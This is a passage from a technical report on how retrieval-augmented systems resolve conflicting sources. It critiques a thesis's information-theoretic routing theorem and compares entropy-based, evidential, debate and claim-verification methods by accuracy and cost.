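- Each rule must beat chance by some margin, and "at most 50%" includes pure chance.
- The error falls as the number of rounds grows, and Guo's argument uses two.
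- The combined rule still reads the same signals, so it can't beat their Bayes error.

In case B from the previous section, where the recency rule errs 11% of the time, a thousand boosted rules would do no better.

Guo concludes that below $H(c)/2$ the Bayes error exceeds 50% and resolution without full verification "cannot outperform random". But the Bayes error for two options never exceeds 50%, because a coin toss is right half the time. The signal that is right 80% of the time is also below this threshold, and it outperforms random guessing.

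### The types and the 50% floor

Guo asserts the link between types and information without deriving it. The reposted parking page and the disagreement about who is president, both from earlier sections, are counterexamples to that link.

Guo's own scores also cast doubt on the claim. If metadata nearly determined how shallow conflicts resolve, a good module would get nearly all of them right. The refiner got 27.6% wrong, and the verifier, which read everything, got 26.9% wrong. Perhaps the refiner uses the metadata poorly, or some of the reference answers are wrong. But for an evenly balanced choice between two sources, Fano's inequality guarantees only 0.15 bits of information at an error of 27.6%. The true amount may be higher, but the score doesn't show that it reaches the half bit the theorem requires.

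The fourth step applies the same false inequality to deep conflicts and concludes that no engineering can reduce the error of a metadata-only method below 50%. Guo's experiment contradicts this, since the refiner was right on 58.7% of the deep conflicts, an error of 41.3%.

The measurements are consistent with the theorem's 50% floor only if the refiner reads more than metadata. This is plausible, because "latent" usually refers to a model's internal representations, and those would carry some of the passages' content. But the theorem limits what a module can do with metadata alone, so in that case the experiment doesn't test it.

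### Two collections that break the theorem

A theorem can be true even if its proof is faulty, so the claims are worth checking directly. One warning sign is that the condition $I_{\text{meta}} \ge H(c)/2$ involves only the metadata, while the conclusions compare the lightweight module with a verifier. The difference between the two depends on what the full texts add and how well the verifier reads them, and the condition includes neither.

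In Case A from the previous section, dates settle half of the conflicts and metadata does no better than chance on the rest. This case lies exactly on the threshold, so the theorem classifies it as shallow and predicts a gap of at most 0.7 points between the best metadata rule and a perfect verifier. But the best metadata rule gets 75% right and a perfect verifier gets 100%, so the actual gap is 25 points.

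In another collection, the newer page is right in 88% of conflicts and no other signal helps. The remaining uncertainty is 0.53 bits, so $I_{\text{meta}}$ is 0.47. The collection is therefore deep under the theorem, which predicts that the metadata-only method will trail verification by at least 9 points. But Guo's verifier was right only 73.1% of the time even on the easier group of conflicts. If it did no better here, the recency rule would beat it by about 15 points with almost no computation.

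The figures of 0.7 and 9 points in the theorem's statement are gaps measured in the experiment, one of them rounded down, and do not come from the proof. A better verifier would change both. The phrase "whatever its capacity" likewise rests on the results of a single small module.

A weaker version of that last claim is true. By the data-processing inequality from the previous section, no module that reads only metadata, however large, can extract more information than the metadata contain. But this limit applies at every value of $I_{\text{meta}}$ and tightens smoothly, without a jump, as $I_{\text{meta}}$ falls. If $I_{\text{meta}}$ drops from 0.55 to 0.45 bits, the possible range of the Bayes error moves from 9–23% to 13–28%.

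### Whether conflicts really fall into two groups

The threshold could still be useful if few real conflicts had intermediate values of $I_{\text{meta}}$, as Guo argues in the fifth step. In 12,000 conflicts that the thesis calls NQ-Conflicts, the values peak near $H(c)$ and near zero, with only 7.3% in between.

Such a pattern would help routing, but Guo doesn't explain how the values were obtained. Mutual information is an average over many conflicts, so a value for one conflict has to come from some model's estimate of how certain the metadata make the answer. If that model is overconfident, its estimates will be too close to certainty, which could produce a peak on its own. Near-certainty is also hard to reconcile with a refiner that gets more than a quarter of the shallow conflicts wrong.

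The gap between the peaks wouldn't show that one half is the right cut-off either. If few conflicts lie in the middle, a cut-off at 40% or 60% of $H(c)$ would sort nearly all conflicts the same way as one at 50%. Only the conflicts in the middle could show whether the change is sudden or gradual, and Guo reports no accuracy figures for them.

Guo also argues that the boundary is discrete because a small change in $I_{\text{meta}}$ around the threshold changes which method is best. But any choice between two methods switches at some point. Near the switch the two are usually about equally good, so choosing the wrong one makes little difference. If the threshold were sharp, choosing the wrong method just past it would cause a large loss.

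The accuracy figures don't show whether the threshold is sharp, because Guo reports them for the two groups, not the four types. If verification beat the refiner by 0 points on temporal conflicts, 1.8 on numerical, 4 on entity and 16.5 on semantic ones, the group averages with Guo's mix of types would be 0.7 and 9.2, the same as in the experiment. The benefit of verification would then rise steadily across the first three types, with no break between numerical and entity conflicts.

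In the taxonomy of Yang and colleagues, a conflict's type doesn't always determine whether it is explicit or implicit, since inferential conflicts can be either. Those built from the EntailmentBank dataset count as explicit, because each chain of reasoning leads step by step to a stated conclusion. Those built from the FOLIO dataset count as implicit, because GPT-5 wrote extra premises that alter the conditions along the way. The line between explicit and implicit falls between one inferential step and two, but the number of steps can go higher. That number measures how hard a conflict is to notice, not how hard it is to resolve.

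### The claimed 3.6-fold saving

Guo reports that routing cuts costs 3.6-fold compared with verifying everything, as long as more than 40% of conflicts are shallow. The thesis's own figures don't give that result. If verifying a conflict costs 1 unit, latent refinement costs 0.06. With 46.2% shallow conflicts and perfect routing, the average cost is

$$0.462 \times 0.06 + 0.538 \times 1 = 0.566,$$

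which is a saving of about 1.8-fold. At 40% shallow it is 1.6-fold. A 3.6-fold saving needs about 77% shallow conflicts.

Even a refiner that used no tokens wouldn't bring the saving to 3.6-fold. Verifying the deep conflicts alone takes 0.538 units, so with Guo's mix of conflicts the saving can't exceed 1.9-fold. The 3.6 could be right if shallow conflicts took far more tokens to verify than deep ones, but Guo doesn't suggest that they did. If the 6% and 100% are extra tokens on top of a normal answer, as the thesis's word "overhead" could mean, the saving shrinks to about 1.3-fold.

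The same figures give the overall accuracy of each policy, assuming that the test conflicts had the mix of types that Guo reports.

| Policy | Accuracy | Tokens, relative to verifying everything |
|---|---|---|
| Refine everything | 65.0% | 6% |
| Refine shallow, verify deep | 70.0% | 57% |
| Verify everything | 70.3% | 100% |

Routing lowers accuracy by 0.3 points and uses 43% fewer tokens. This is worthwhile for most services, even at half the advertised saving.

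The calculation assumes the router makes no mistakes. If it misrouted a random 10% of each group, accuracy would fall to about 69.5% and the cost would barely change. Real routing errors may do more damage if they fall mostly on unusually hard conflicts. Contradictions that the detector misses never reach the router.

### What a developer can still use

The routing design can work without the theorem if there is a way to sort conflicts into groups and evidence that metadata is about as accurate as full verification in some of them. Guo's experiment provides that evidence for one module, one verifier and one set of conflicts. In other settings, temporal and numerical conflicts are a reasonable first guess for the groups metadata can resolve, but that guess could be wrong for a collection full of reposts.

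A developer can replace the threshold with a direct measurement, which doesn't require estimating $I_{\text{meta}}$, by labelling a sample of conflicts from the system's own collection, running both methods on it, and comparing their accuracy for each type of conflict. Grouping the same sample by the metadata method's confidence and comparing the two methods within each group would also show whether the benefit of verification jumps or rises gradually.

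The measurement should also cover the verifier. In Guo's experiment, the verifier was wrong on about a third of the deep conflicts and more than a quarter of the shallow ones, so 30% of answers would be wrong even with perfect routing. A verifier that was 10 points more accurate on deep conflicts would raise overall accuracy by about 5 points, as much as routing gains over using the refiner for everything.

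## Other uses of entropy: source weights and the model's own uncertainty

The metadata information $I_{\text{meta}}$ measures how much metadata reduces uncertainty about which source is right. Other systems compute the entropy of different things, such as the scores assigned to the sources or a language model's next-word probabilities. These entropies can be low even when the answer is wrong. Suppose a model reads one well-written page with a false parking fee and puts 99% of its probability on that fee. The entropy of its output is about 0.08 bits, but if half of such pages are wrong, the uncertainty about whether the page is right is 1 bit.

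### Source weights from uneven scores

In factual conflicts, ConflictRAG uses entropy to weight its five criteria for ranking sources: authority, recency, relevance, specificity and consistency with the other sources. A language model scores each source from 0 to 1 on all five. For each criterion $j$, the system divides the scores of the $m$ sources by their sum to get shares $p_{ij}$, and computes

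$$E_j = \sum_i p_{ij}\log_m\frac{1}{p_{ij}}, \qquad w_j = \frac{1-E_j}{\sum_k (1-E_k)}.$$

$E_j$ is 1 when every source scores the same and 0 when one source has the whole total, so the weight $w_j$ grows as the scores become more uneven. The system then ranks the sources with TOPSIS, a method from decision analysis. TOPSIS defines a hypothetical source with the best weighted score on every criterion and another with the worst, and ranks the real sources by how close they are to the best one relative to the worst.

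No step uses information about which source was right. This saves labelling but lets a criterion unrelated to the truth dominate. In an invented example, the city's notice correctly gives the fee as 2.00 euros in a single line, while a travel site wrongly gives 2.50 in a long text about meters, payment apps and fines.

| Criterion | City notice | Travel site | $E_j$ | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
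| Authority | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.18 |
| Recency | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 | 0 |
| Relevance | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
| Specificity | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| Consistency | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

Specificity gets 82% of the weight because the two sources differ most on it in relative terms, but the amount of detail about payment apps doesn't show whether the fee is right. With these weights and unscaled scores, the travel site wins by 0.78 to 0.22, whereas the city notice would win by 0.57 to 0.43 if the weights were equal.

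The method did well in its own test, where authority (0.312) and recency (0.245) received the largest weights. Wang and colleagues compared its choices with human judgements on 200 factual conflicts, and it chose the right source in 82.7% of them, compared with 71.2% for equal weights and 78.3% for a language model that simply picked a source. The lead over the language model is about nine conflicts, so it could be chance. The lead over equal weights is larger, presumably because sources that stood out on authority or recency in that sample also tended to be right. That may not hold in another collection. A developer who has labelled conflicts can instead fit the weights to which source was right, so that they reflect how well each attribute predicts correctness.

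### Keeping the facts that unsettle the model

TruthfulRAG looks at the entropy of the model's own output. Liu, Shang and Zhang, in *TruthfulRAG*, designed it for conflicts between documents and the model's memory. The model turns the retrieved text into triples such as (street parking, hourly fee, 2.50 euros), which the system links into a graph, and the system selects paths through the graph that bear on the question. The model then answers once without any path and once with each path. For every answer, the system averages the entropy of the likeliest next tokens (words or pieces of words) over the length of the answer. It keeps a path $p$ only if

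$$\Delta H_p = H(\text{answer with } p) - H(\text{answer without } p) > \tau.$$

This keeps the paths that make the model less sure, on the reasoning that they probably contradict its memory and that the memory is wrong. The first claim is plausible, but the second is an assumption, since a false page can also make the model less sure of a correct answer.

The published thresholds are also puzzling, with $\tau$ set to 1 for two of the models and 3 for Qwen2.5-7B. If the entropy covers ten candidate tokens, like the system's other top-k settings, it can't exceed $\log_2 10 \approx 3.3$ bits. A path would then pass a threshold of 3 only if it took the model from near-certainty to an almost uniform distribution over those tokens. Few real facts could do that, so the software may not follow the formula exactly.

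With GPT-4o-mini, average accuracy on four datasets was 78.8%, compared with 68.6% for ordinary RAG. Most of this gain remained when Liu and colleagues removed the entropy filter and kept the graph, with accuracy falling by only 0.2 to 2.9 points. The datasets also seem to reward agreement with the supplied text. Without documents, GPT-4o-mini scored 68.7% on the conflict-free version of SQuAD and 11.2% on the version with conflicts, which suggests that many expected answers in the second version come from altered passages.

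Pham and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, independently tested whether methods answer correctly or just follow the supplied text. Their benchmark, GRACE, keeps each question fixed and changes only the supplied facts. A method's score is its percentage of correct answers minus its percentage of wrong ones. With Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, the official TruthfulRAG code scored 68.0 when the supplied facts were right and −70.7 when they were wrong. A plain prompt scored higher in both cases, with 70.5 and −63.9.

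### When a model settles on one side

In *Accommodate Knowledge Conflicts in Retrieval-augmented LLMs* (AAAI 2026), Wang, Xu and colleagues study when a model commits to one side of a conflict. They define uncertainty as $H(O \mid R, Q)$, the entropy of the response $O$ given the retrieved text $R$ and the question $Q$. (Here $R$ is the text, not the right answer as in earlier sections.) They split the information in the text into a part $I_s$ that agrees with the model's memory and a part $I_c$ that contradicts it, and they claim that uncertainty falls as the gap $|I_c - I_s|$ grows.

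The derivation uses the claim that $p(o \mid r, q)$, the probability of an answer $o$, is proportional to $I_c - I_s$. This can't be literally true, because $I_c - I_s$ is the same for every answer and can be negative. The paper calls it a first-order proxy for an exponential and says that its conclusions require only that the exponential be monotonic.

The experiment is better evidence. Five open models received different mixtures of passages that supported and contradicted their memory, and the share of questions on which they chose neither side peaked when there were two of each. This is believable, and it means that a model's uncertainty can reveal an evenly balanced conflict. But balance depends on how much text supports each side, so four false passages and no true one would be as unbalanced as four true passages and no false one.

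Swin-VIB, the method built on this analysis, splits the retrieved text into windows of seven tokens. Small classifiers take the language model's attention to each window (how strongly its tokens draw on one another) as input and estimate whether one side dominates the window. The system drops windows that score below 0.68. Positive training examples are windows taken entirely from one passage, whether that passage agrees with the model's memory or contradicts it. Negative examples come from texts that switch between two passages every four tokens.

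The classifiers therefore never learn which passages are true, and a window from a false page counts as a good one. Real pages don't switch between sources every four tokens, so in use nearly every window comes from a single source. The filter may mostly remove uninformative text, since in a small human check, 76% of the discarded windows contained no clear information for either side.

Swin-VIB still raised Llama 2 7B's accuracy on the ConflictQA dataset from 79.7% to 84.0%. But without passages, the model had answered only 20.6% of the questions correctly, so it could score well there by following the retrieved text. With Swin-VIB, it corrected 98.2% of its initially wrong answers but kept only 29.4% of its initially right ones, compared with 16.9% without the filter.

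### Disagreement kept as uncertainty

*EvidentialRAG* comes closer to the conflicts between documents that this report is about. A small evaluator model reads each passage and gives every candidate answer an evidence score of zero or more. The scores define a Dirichlet distribution, which describes how likely each possible split of probability between the answers is, and which narrows as evidence accumulates. With $M$ candidate answers and evidence $e_j$ for answer $j$, the passage's belief in that answer and its leftover ignorance are

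$$b_j = \frac{e_j}{S}, \qquad u = \frac{M}{S}, \qquad S = M + \sum_j e_j.$$

An irrelevant passage has no evidence for anything, so its ignorance is 1.

EvidentialRAG combines passages with a variant of the Dempster-Shafer rule, which merges evidence and can leave some belief unassigned, as "ignorance". The rule multiplies each mass from one passage by each mass from the other. A product supports an answer if both masses back that answer, or if one backs it and the other is ignorance. The product of the two ignorance masses, $h$, remains ignorance. The products of masses that back different answers add up to the conflict $K$. The classical rule discards $K$ and rescales the rest. EvidentialRAG instead moves 60% of $K$ into ignorance and shares out the remaining mass in proportion to each answer's support. If the final ignorance is below 0.35, the system answers directly. From 0.35 up to 0.65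 it explains the disagreement, and from 0.65 it abstains.

Suppose the evaluator gives the 2.00 page and the 2.50 page each an evidence score of 8 for the fee it states. Each page then has a belief of 0.8 and an ignorance of 0.2. The conflict is $0.8 \times 0.8 = 0.64$, and the combined ignorance is $0.04 + 0.6 \times 0.64 \approx 0.42$, so the system reports the disagreement. Under the classical rule, the ignorance would be 0.11, and the system would answer directly even though the two fees are equally supported. The table extends the calculation to other sets of equally strong pages.

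| Fees on the pages, in order of combination | Final ignorance | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2.00, 2.50 | 0.42 | Reports the disagreement |
| 2.50, 2.50 | 0.04 | Answers 2.50 |
| 2.50, 2.50, 2.00 | 0.47 | Reports the disagreement |
| 2.00, 2.50, 2.50 | 0.22 | Answers 2.50 |

The last two rows contain the same three pages in different orders. The rule combines pages one at a time, and each later page dilutes the conflict from earlier ones. If the true fee is 2.00 and both 2.50 pages copy one old text, the order determines whether the user learns of the disagreement. A developer could avoid this by combining all the passages in one step, or by also checking the average conflict between pairs, which the system already calculates but uses only for diagnosis.

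In tests on a subset of the CRAG benchmark with ambiguous or contradictory evidence, 34.8% of EvidentialRAG's responses contained an unsupported or contradicted claim, compared with 45.3% for the strongest baseline. Its "conflict resolution rate" was 51.2%, compared with 35.2% for the baseline, but this counts responses that describe the disagreement without committing to a side, so it doesn't measure how often the system finds the right source. Using the classical fusion rule instead raised the rate of unsupported claims to 45.6%.

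When the researchers raised the two thresholds from 0.20 and 0.50 to 0.50 and 0.80, abstentions fell from 48.5% to 28.4%. Oddly, unsupported claims also fell, from 38.2% to 32.1%. A system that abstains less would normally make more unsupported claims, so the ignorance score may not track the risk of error closely. The paper also acknowledges that its method treats every passage as equally reliable, a limitation that matters more for conflicts.

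### A fluent false page

All these methods have the most trouble when a persuasive false source makes the model certain of a wrong answer. *When Evidence Conflicts* (Han, Lan and Kilicoglu, 2026) tests this case with 920 yes/no health questions, each paired with one web page that supports the right answer and one that contradicts it. Six open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters answered the questions under five conditions. The AUC in the table measures how well a model's confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

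| Pages in the prompt | Mean accuracy | Mean AUC of confidence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.4% | 0.665 |
| Correct page only | 91.6% | 0.813 |
| Both, correct page first | 82.5% | 0.754 |
| Both, false page first | 71.4% | 0.654 |
| False page only | 42.5% | 0.477 |

With only the false page, confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. One question was whether exercise can lower cholesterol, and the benchmark's answer is yes. Qwen3-8B answered yes without documents and no with the false page. With both pages, it gave the answer supported by whichever page came first, and its confidence was 1.000 in all four cases.

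Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2025), in *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, found the same pattern with a different measure of uncertainty. Misleading passages led three models to give wrong answers to questions they usually got right from memory, and measured uncertainty was lower for those wrong answers than for the right ones. Warnings in the prompt don't reliably prevent such errors. In *When Context Misleads* (2026), Qwen2.5-14B answered 91.5% of the questions in one dataset correctly from memory, but 42.0% when given misleading passages and a prompt telling it to be sceptical of them.

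The four methods fare differently on the cholesterol question.

- ConflictRAG's weights have nothing to compare if only the false page arrives. With both pages, the choice depends on which criterion happens to differ most.
- TruthfulRAG's formula would reject both pages. The correct page alone raises the entropy by only about 0.03 bits, far below the published thresholds of 1 and 3, and the false page doesn't raise it noticeably. The model would fall back on its memory, which is right here but wouldn't always be.
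- Swin-VIB has no reason to reject windows from either page, because each comes from a single source.
- EvidentialRAG would report the disagreement if it had both pages and scored each strongly. With the false page alone, it would answer no without a warning.

Measures of disagreement can't show which side is right. AdaCAD, a method that adjusts a model's word probabilities, gives the document more weight the more the document changes the model's prediction. It measures the change with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which doesn't change when the two distributions are swapped. A correct document that contradicts a wrong memory can therefore produce the same value as a wrong document that contradicts a correct memory. Pham and Tran prove that if the value is independent of which side is right, no rule that uses it can beat the best rule that ignores it.

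They also checked that condition. With Llama 3.1 8B and wrong contexts, AdaCAD's weight averaged 0.345 on questions the model could answer from memory and 0.343 on those it got wrong. On the 267 questions the model could answer, AdaCAD gave a wrong answer 69.7% of the time, compared with 19.9% for a plain prompt. The proof covers only symmetric measures, and an entropy change like TruthfulRAG's isn't symmetric, so the only evidence against it is the test results.

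### When the model's uncertainty is still a useful trigger

High uncertainty is a reason to check an answer, but the check is still needed when uncertainty is low. Uncertainty is most useful as a signal in three situations.

- The model answers from memory. On the trivia questions of TriviaQA, the average log-probability of the answer's tokens had an AUC of 0.77 to 0.81 across the three models that Zhou and colleagues tested. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, it was only 0.55 to 0.60.
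- At least one correct document is in the prompt, as in the middle rows of the table above.
- The evidence is evenly balanced, as in the two-against-two mixtures.

A system usually can't tell whether a correct document is among those it retrieved, so it needs another way to check confident answers. One option is to ask again with the documents in reverse order. In the experiment by Han and colleagues, this changed 18.6% of the answers, including the cholesterol answer that the confidence check missed. It takes one more call to the model and can't help when every document is false.

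Han and colleagues instead trained a detector on labelled answers to estimate the risk that a confident answer is wrong, and combined this estimate with the model's confidence. When the system answered only the quarter or so of questions with the best combined scores, accuracy was 33.4 points higher than with confidence alone if all the retrieved pages were false, and 14.4 points higher if a false page came before a true one. But they trained a separate detector for each condition, and in live use the condition is unknown. A version trained on drops in confidence instead of labelled errors had an AUC of 0.460 with only false pages, no better than chance.

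Pham and Tran replace the single uncertainty score with separate estimates of how reliable the model's knowledge and the retrieved contexts are. The model writes down what it knows in a separate step, and a small network trained on labelled facts estimates how likely each note is to be true. For the contexts, the operator states what share is usually right. With Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, the system scored 17.9 on wrong contexts, compared with −63.9 for the plain prompt, and 64.3 on right ones, compared with 70.5. On questions about housing law, where the model was wrong 60% of the time, the system scored 2.0 and the plain prompt 11.4.

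## What full verification does, what it costs and where it fails

Dates, source scores and a model's own confidence can all favour a false page. Full verification tries to do better by examining the pages themselves, and it can add four things to the cheap signals:

- It reads whole passages.
- It aligns statements by entity, period and scope, so that it compares only statements about the same thing.
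- It traces a claim to its origin.
- It fetches new evidence when the retrieved pages can't decide the matter.

Most procedures below do only the first two. These are enough for the zone variant of the parking example, but the repost usually requires tracing, and the forged date requires new evidence.

Fetching evidence well takes more than repeating the first search. *Negation is Not Semantic* (2026), on biomedical question answering, searches separately for passages that support a claim and passages that contradict it. The search for support can be strict because a few good passages are enough, but the search for contradictions has to miss as little as possible. A system that searched only for support could find several pages confirming the 2.50 fee and miss the city's own tariff notice.

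### Asking several times and voting

The simplest procedure is self-consistency, the repeated sampling and voting that Guo used as the verifier in *The Deterministic Horizon*. Five samples take about five times as much compute as one.

A majority of samples, like a majority of sources, is more accurate than a single one only if each is right more often than not. Voting therefore helps correct random slips, such as misreading a row in a table, but not errors caused by a misleading page. On the cholesterol question that Han and colleagues used, the model's confidence in its wrong answer was 1.000, so almost all further samples would have repeated it.

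### Splitting a claim into parts

Claim decomposition breaks a statement into smaller ones and checks each separately. "Parking has cost 2.50 euros across the whole city since January 2025 because the council cut its subsidy" has at least four parts: the amount, the area, the starting date and the reason. This makes alignment easier, because each part concerns a single attribute.

Combining the verdicts on the separate parts of a claim is difficult. *CoVer* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a post claiming that a new study links COVID-19 vaccines to a rise in excess deaths. The evidence may support the rise in deaths but refute the link to vaccines. A system that counts parts would then call the post half right, even though its main point is false.

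In tests on the 287 human-confirmed CONFACT claims, ClaimDecomp, a decomposition method, got 82.2% right at a cost of half a cent per claim. Always answering "no" would score the same, although ClaimDecomp did identify some of the true claims.

### One agent per document

The debate method of Wang, Prasad and colleagues is called MADAM-RAG. It works as follows:

1. Each copy of the model receives the question and one document, and answers from that document alone.
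2. An aggregator, another copy, reads all the answers and writes a joint answer with an explanation.
3. Each copy reads the joint answer and explanation, then keeps or revises its own answer.
4. The debate ends when no copy changes its answer, or after three rounds.

Because a separate agent argues for each document, a single page about the professor Michael Jordan is less likely to be overlooked among several about the basketball player.

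The researchers tested this on their RAMDocs benchmark. Each question has 5.53 documents on average, of which 3.84 support a valid answer and the rest are false or irrelevant. They made the false documents by replacing the correct name or value in a real document with a plausible wrong one. A response counts as correct only if it includes every valid answer and no answer that comes only from a false document. They also used FaithEval, where the documents conflict but only one answer is right.

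| Model | FaithEval, one prompt | FaithEval, debate | RAMDocs, one prompt | RAMDocs, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 27.3% | 43.1% | 32.6% | 34.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 38.5% | 57.7% | 20.6% | 26.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 21.0% | 38.5% | 25.0% | 28.0% |

Debate added 16 to 19 points on FaithEval but only 2 to 6 on RAMDocs, where about two thirds or more of the responses still failed the strict test. The models date from 2024, and current ones would probably score higher with either method.

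Wang, Prasad and colleagues don't report costs, but their design determines the number of calls. The average RAMDocs question takes about 20 calls over three rounds. It takes 13 even if no copy changes its answer, because the system needs a second round to find that out. At roughly $0.003 per call, the price of a single GPT-4o call in Zhang and colleagues' tests, a full three-round debate would cost about six cents. On FaithEval with Llama, the second and third rounds together added 5.3 points to the first round's score.

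The debate has a limited ability to expose a false document because each copy sees only its own document and the summary. A false answer loses only if the other copies can point out something wrong with it. Many models have learned in training that the basketball player wasn't born in 1998, but they are much less likely to have learned a city's parking fee. If they haven't, the copy defending 2.50 has no reason to change its answer.

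Accuracy also depends on the number of false documents. The researchers took 200 questions with two valid answers, each backed by one document, and added one to three documents that all supported the same false answer. Accuracy with a single prompt fell by 46 points. Debate was more accurate regardless of how many false documents were added, but its accuracy also fell as their number grew.

### Scoring each piece of evidence

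CoVer gives most of the final decision to a formula instead of a debate. It takes a claim with up to ten pieces of evidence and labels the claim "supported" or "refuted":

1. A program puts each piece into the same format, with its text, web address and any ratings.
2. One call per piece decides whether it supports the claim, refutes it or is irrelevant. The same call gives four scores from 0 to 1: how directly the piece addresses the claim, how well its entity, time, place and numbers match, how reliable its source is, and how much factual content it has. The average is the piece's quality.
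3. The program adds up the quality on each side and picks the larger total, with ties going to "refuted". It drops weak pieces from the winning side, and another call checks whether the remaining ones establish the claim.
4. If the result is "supported", a last call rejects it when the evidence only quotes a rumour, repeats a headline, or concerns a different entity or time.

With GPT-4o, CoVer got 88.4% of the human-confirmed CONFACT claims right and 89.4% of the larger set, compared with 82.2% and 79.5%, respectively, for always answering "no". CoVer's results are clearly better than those Ge and colleagues got from outlet ratings.

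Zhang and colleagues also built a dataset, ContraNote, from Community Notes, which lets users of the social network X attach corrections to posts and rate one another's notes. In ContraNote's Conflict task, the notes on a post disagree about whether the post is misleading. A post counts as refuted if raters found at least one critical note helpful, and 81.5% of the posts are refuted.

The next table compares costs and results on this task. FacTool checks a claim in one pass, FactCheckGPT splits it into parts, FIRE checks whether the evidence is sufficient, and ConflictRes looks for discrepancies between passages. In the "repeated" rows, the number of calls matches CoVer's and a majority vote decides the answer, which is a form of self-consistency. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on supported and refuted posts, so always giving the same answer scores 50%.

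| Method | Calls | Input tokens | Output tokens | Price per request | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoVer | 5.34 | 1,275 | 271 | $0.0059 | 86.0% | 64.5% |
| FacTool | 1 | 628 | 180 | $0.0034 | 71.1% | 71.2% |
| FacTool, repeated | 5.34 | 3,262 | 852 | $0.0167 | 84.0% | 65.1% |
| FactCheckGPT | 1 | 635 | 357 | $0.0052 | 72.2% | 62.9% |
| FactCheckGPT, repeated | 5.34 | 3,298 | 1,461 | $0.0229 | 83.0% | 61.4% |
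| FIRE | 1 | 633 | 275 | $0.0043 | 72.2% | 68.5% |
| FIRE, repeated | 5.34 | 3,288 | 1,530 | $0.0235 | 85.5% | 63.9% |
| Ge and colleagues' method | 1 | 632 | 196 | $0.0035 | 82.8% | 76.1% |
| Ge and colleagues' method, repeated | 5.34 | 3,283 | 938 | $0.0176 | 85.5% | 66.0% |
| ConflictRes | 1 | 632 | 189 | $0.0035 | 81.3% | 71.8% |

CoVer is the most accurate, but it recognised only 31.4% of the supported posts, against 97.6% of the refuted ones, because it answers "refuted" at every doubtful step. One call to Ge and colleagues' method recognised 65.7% of the supported posts and cost less. Which method is better depends on whether it is worse to endorse a false post or to reject an accurate one.

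The published percentages are consistent with a test set of about 200 posts, of which only about 35 were supported, so differences of a few points mean little. Zhang and colleagues found no significant difference between CoVer and Ge and colleagues' method on this task.

Voting raised accuracy but lowered balanced accuracy for all four repeated methods. Ties counted as "refuted", and voting tended to produce the more common answer. F1 averaged over the two labels rose for three of the methods, so voting removed some false "supported" verdicts. In a task about choosing the better note, where the two answers were equally common, voting raised FacTool's accuracy from 59.8% to 78.0% but lowered FIRE's from 64.5% to 61.0%. CoVer scored 88.5% on that task without voting.

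CoVer costs about a third as much as the cheapest repeated baseline because most of its calls read one short piece of evidence, while a repeated baseline reads all the evidence in every call. CoVer's cost grows with the amount of evidence because it makes one call per piece plus one or two more. Its average of 5.34 calls therefore implies only three or four pieces per case. Ten pieces would take 11 or 12 calls, and each call would cost more if the evidence were full web pages, which are much longer than notes on X.

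The cost comparison also includes MADAM-RAG, run as a single call costing $0.0032. Its F1 averaged over both labels was 47.7 on the Conflict task, barely above the 44.9 from always answering "refuted". But one call can't run a debate between several copies of a model, so this result is weak evidence about the method Wang, Prasad and colleagues designed.

Another doubt about CoVer is that its input included the same kind of note ratings that determined the right answers. Zhang and colleagues tested a rule that answers "refuted" only if some note is both helpful and critical. By the dataset's definition this rule should always be right, yet it scored 81.5%, the same as always answering "refuted", so the test probably didn't run as described. More reassuringly, CoVer's averaged F1 was still 87.5 after they removed the rating fields. This was apparently on the note-choosing task, where it had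 scored 88.5 with them.

### Training a model to write out its checks

A model can also learn to verify within a single reply. *From Evidence to Judgment* trained four open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on 862 examples to write a trace before answering. In the trace, the model gives each document a verdict (supports, partially supports or irrelevant) and a key fact, then picks one of Cattan and colleagues' five conflict types. It then writes either an answer with citations or a fixed refusal sentence.

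The test had 736 questions, and for 128 of them the documents didn't contain enough to answer. Training most improved the models' choice between answering and refusing. The untrained models had a refusal F1 of at most 0.429 and the trained ones at least 0.826, regardless of prompt length. Prompting alone was much less reliable. Three smaller models refused none of the 128 unanswerable questions when given only instructions to take notes on each document. With worked examples of the reasoning, each refused between 32 and 85.

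But the trained models were no better at finding the right fact. On questions with a single correct answer, they gave it more often than the untrained models in 7 of 12 comparisons, about what chance would produce. With the shortest prompt, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell from 75.7% to 68.6% after training. Giving models the true conflict type raised the share of responses that suited it by only 1.3 points on average.

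The trace makes a reply about ten times as long, so output costs rise about tenfold, but the system needs only one call. For a parking assistant, a trained trace would mainly stop the assistant from answering when neither page gives a fee. It wouldn't make the assistant much better at choosing between fees of 2.00 and 2.50.

### Review when a document enters the collection

Zahweh and colleagues check for conflicts when someone adds a document, so that a reviewer can settle them before any user asks a question. The system compares each new chunk with its 30 nearest neighbours and keeps those that come from other files and are similar enough. GPT-4o-mini then judges whether each remaining pair conflicts. If it flags a conflict, the reviewer sees both texts and the model's reasoning.

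The judge also outputs a confidence score, and the researchers set the threshold for flagging a conflict low, at 0.40, because a false alarm requires only one decision from the reviewer, while a missed conflict enters the collection unnoticed. But on two standard test sets, every conflict verdict had a confidence between 0.85 and 0.99, so the threshold never changed a result. Moving it to any other value below 0.85 would not have changed the number of reviews either.

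The main test split 100 documents, each in an original and an altered version, into 860 chunks. The judge examined 617 pairs. It found 78.7% of the real conflicts among them, and 95.1% of the pairs it flagged were real conflicts. The reviewer received 173 items, of which 7 were false alarms. Reviewing them at two minutes each would take almost six hours. An ordinary collection, with fewer contradictory versions, would take less time to review.

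With the review, an altered chunk reached the prompt for 18% of affected questions, down from 85%. Accuracy on those questions rose from 61.0% to 63.5% with one way of ranking chunks and from 51.0% to 56.5% with another, but neither gain was statistically significant. The reviewer was simulated and always picked the right version, so review by real people would probably help less.

Checking at upload took 617 calls to the judge in total. The same system can also compare the top five chunks for every question, which took 9.7 calls per question, so checking at upload takes fewer calls once users have asked about 64 questions. The question-time check is still useful, because it gave a warning for 81% of the affected questions where both versions were in the prompt.

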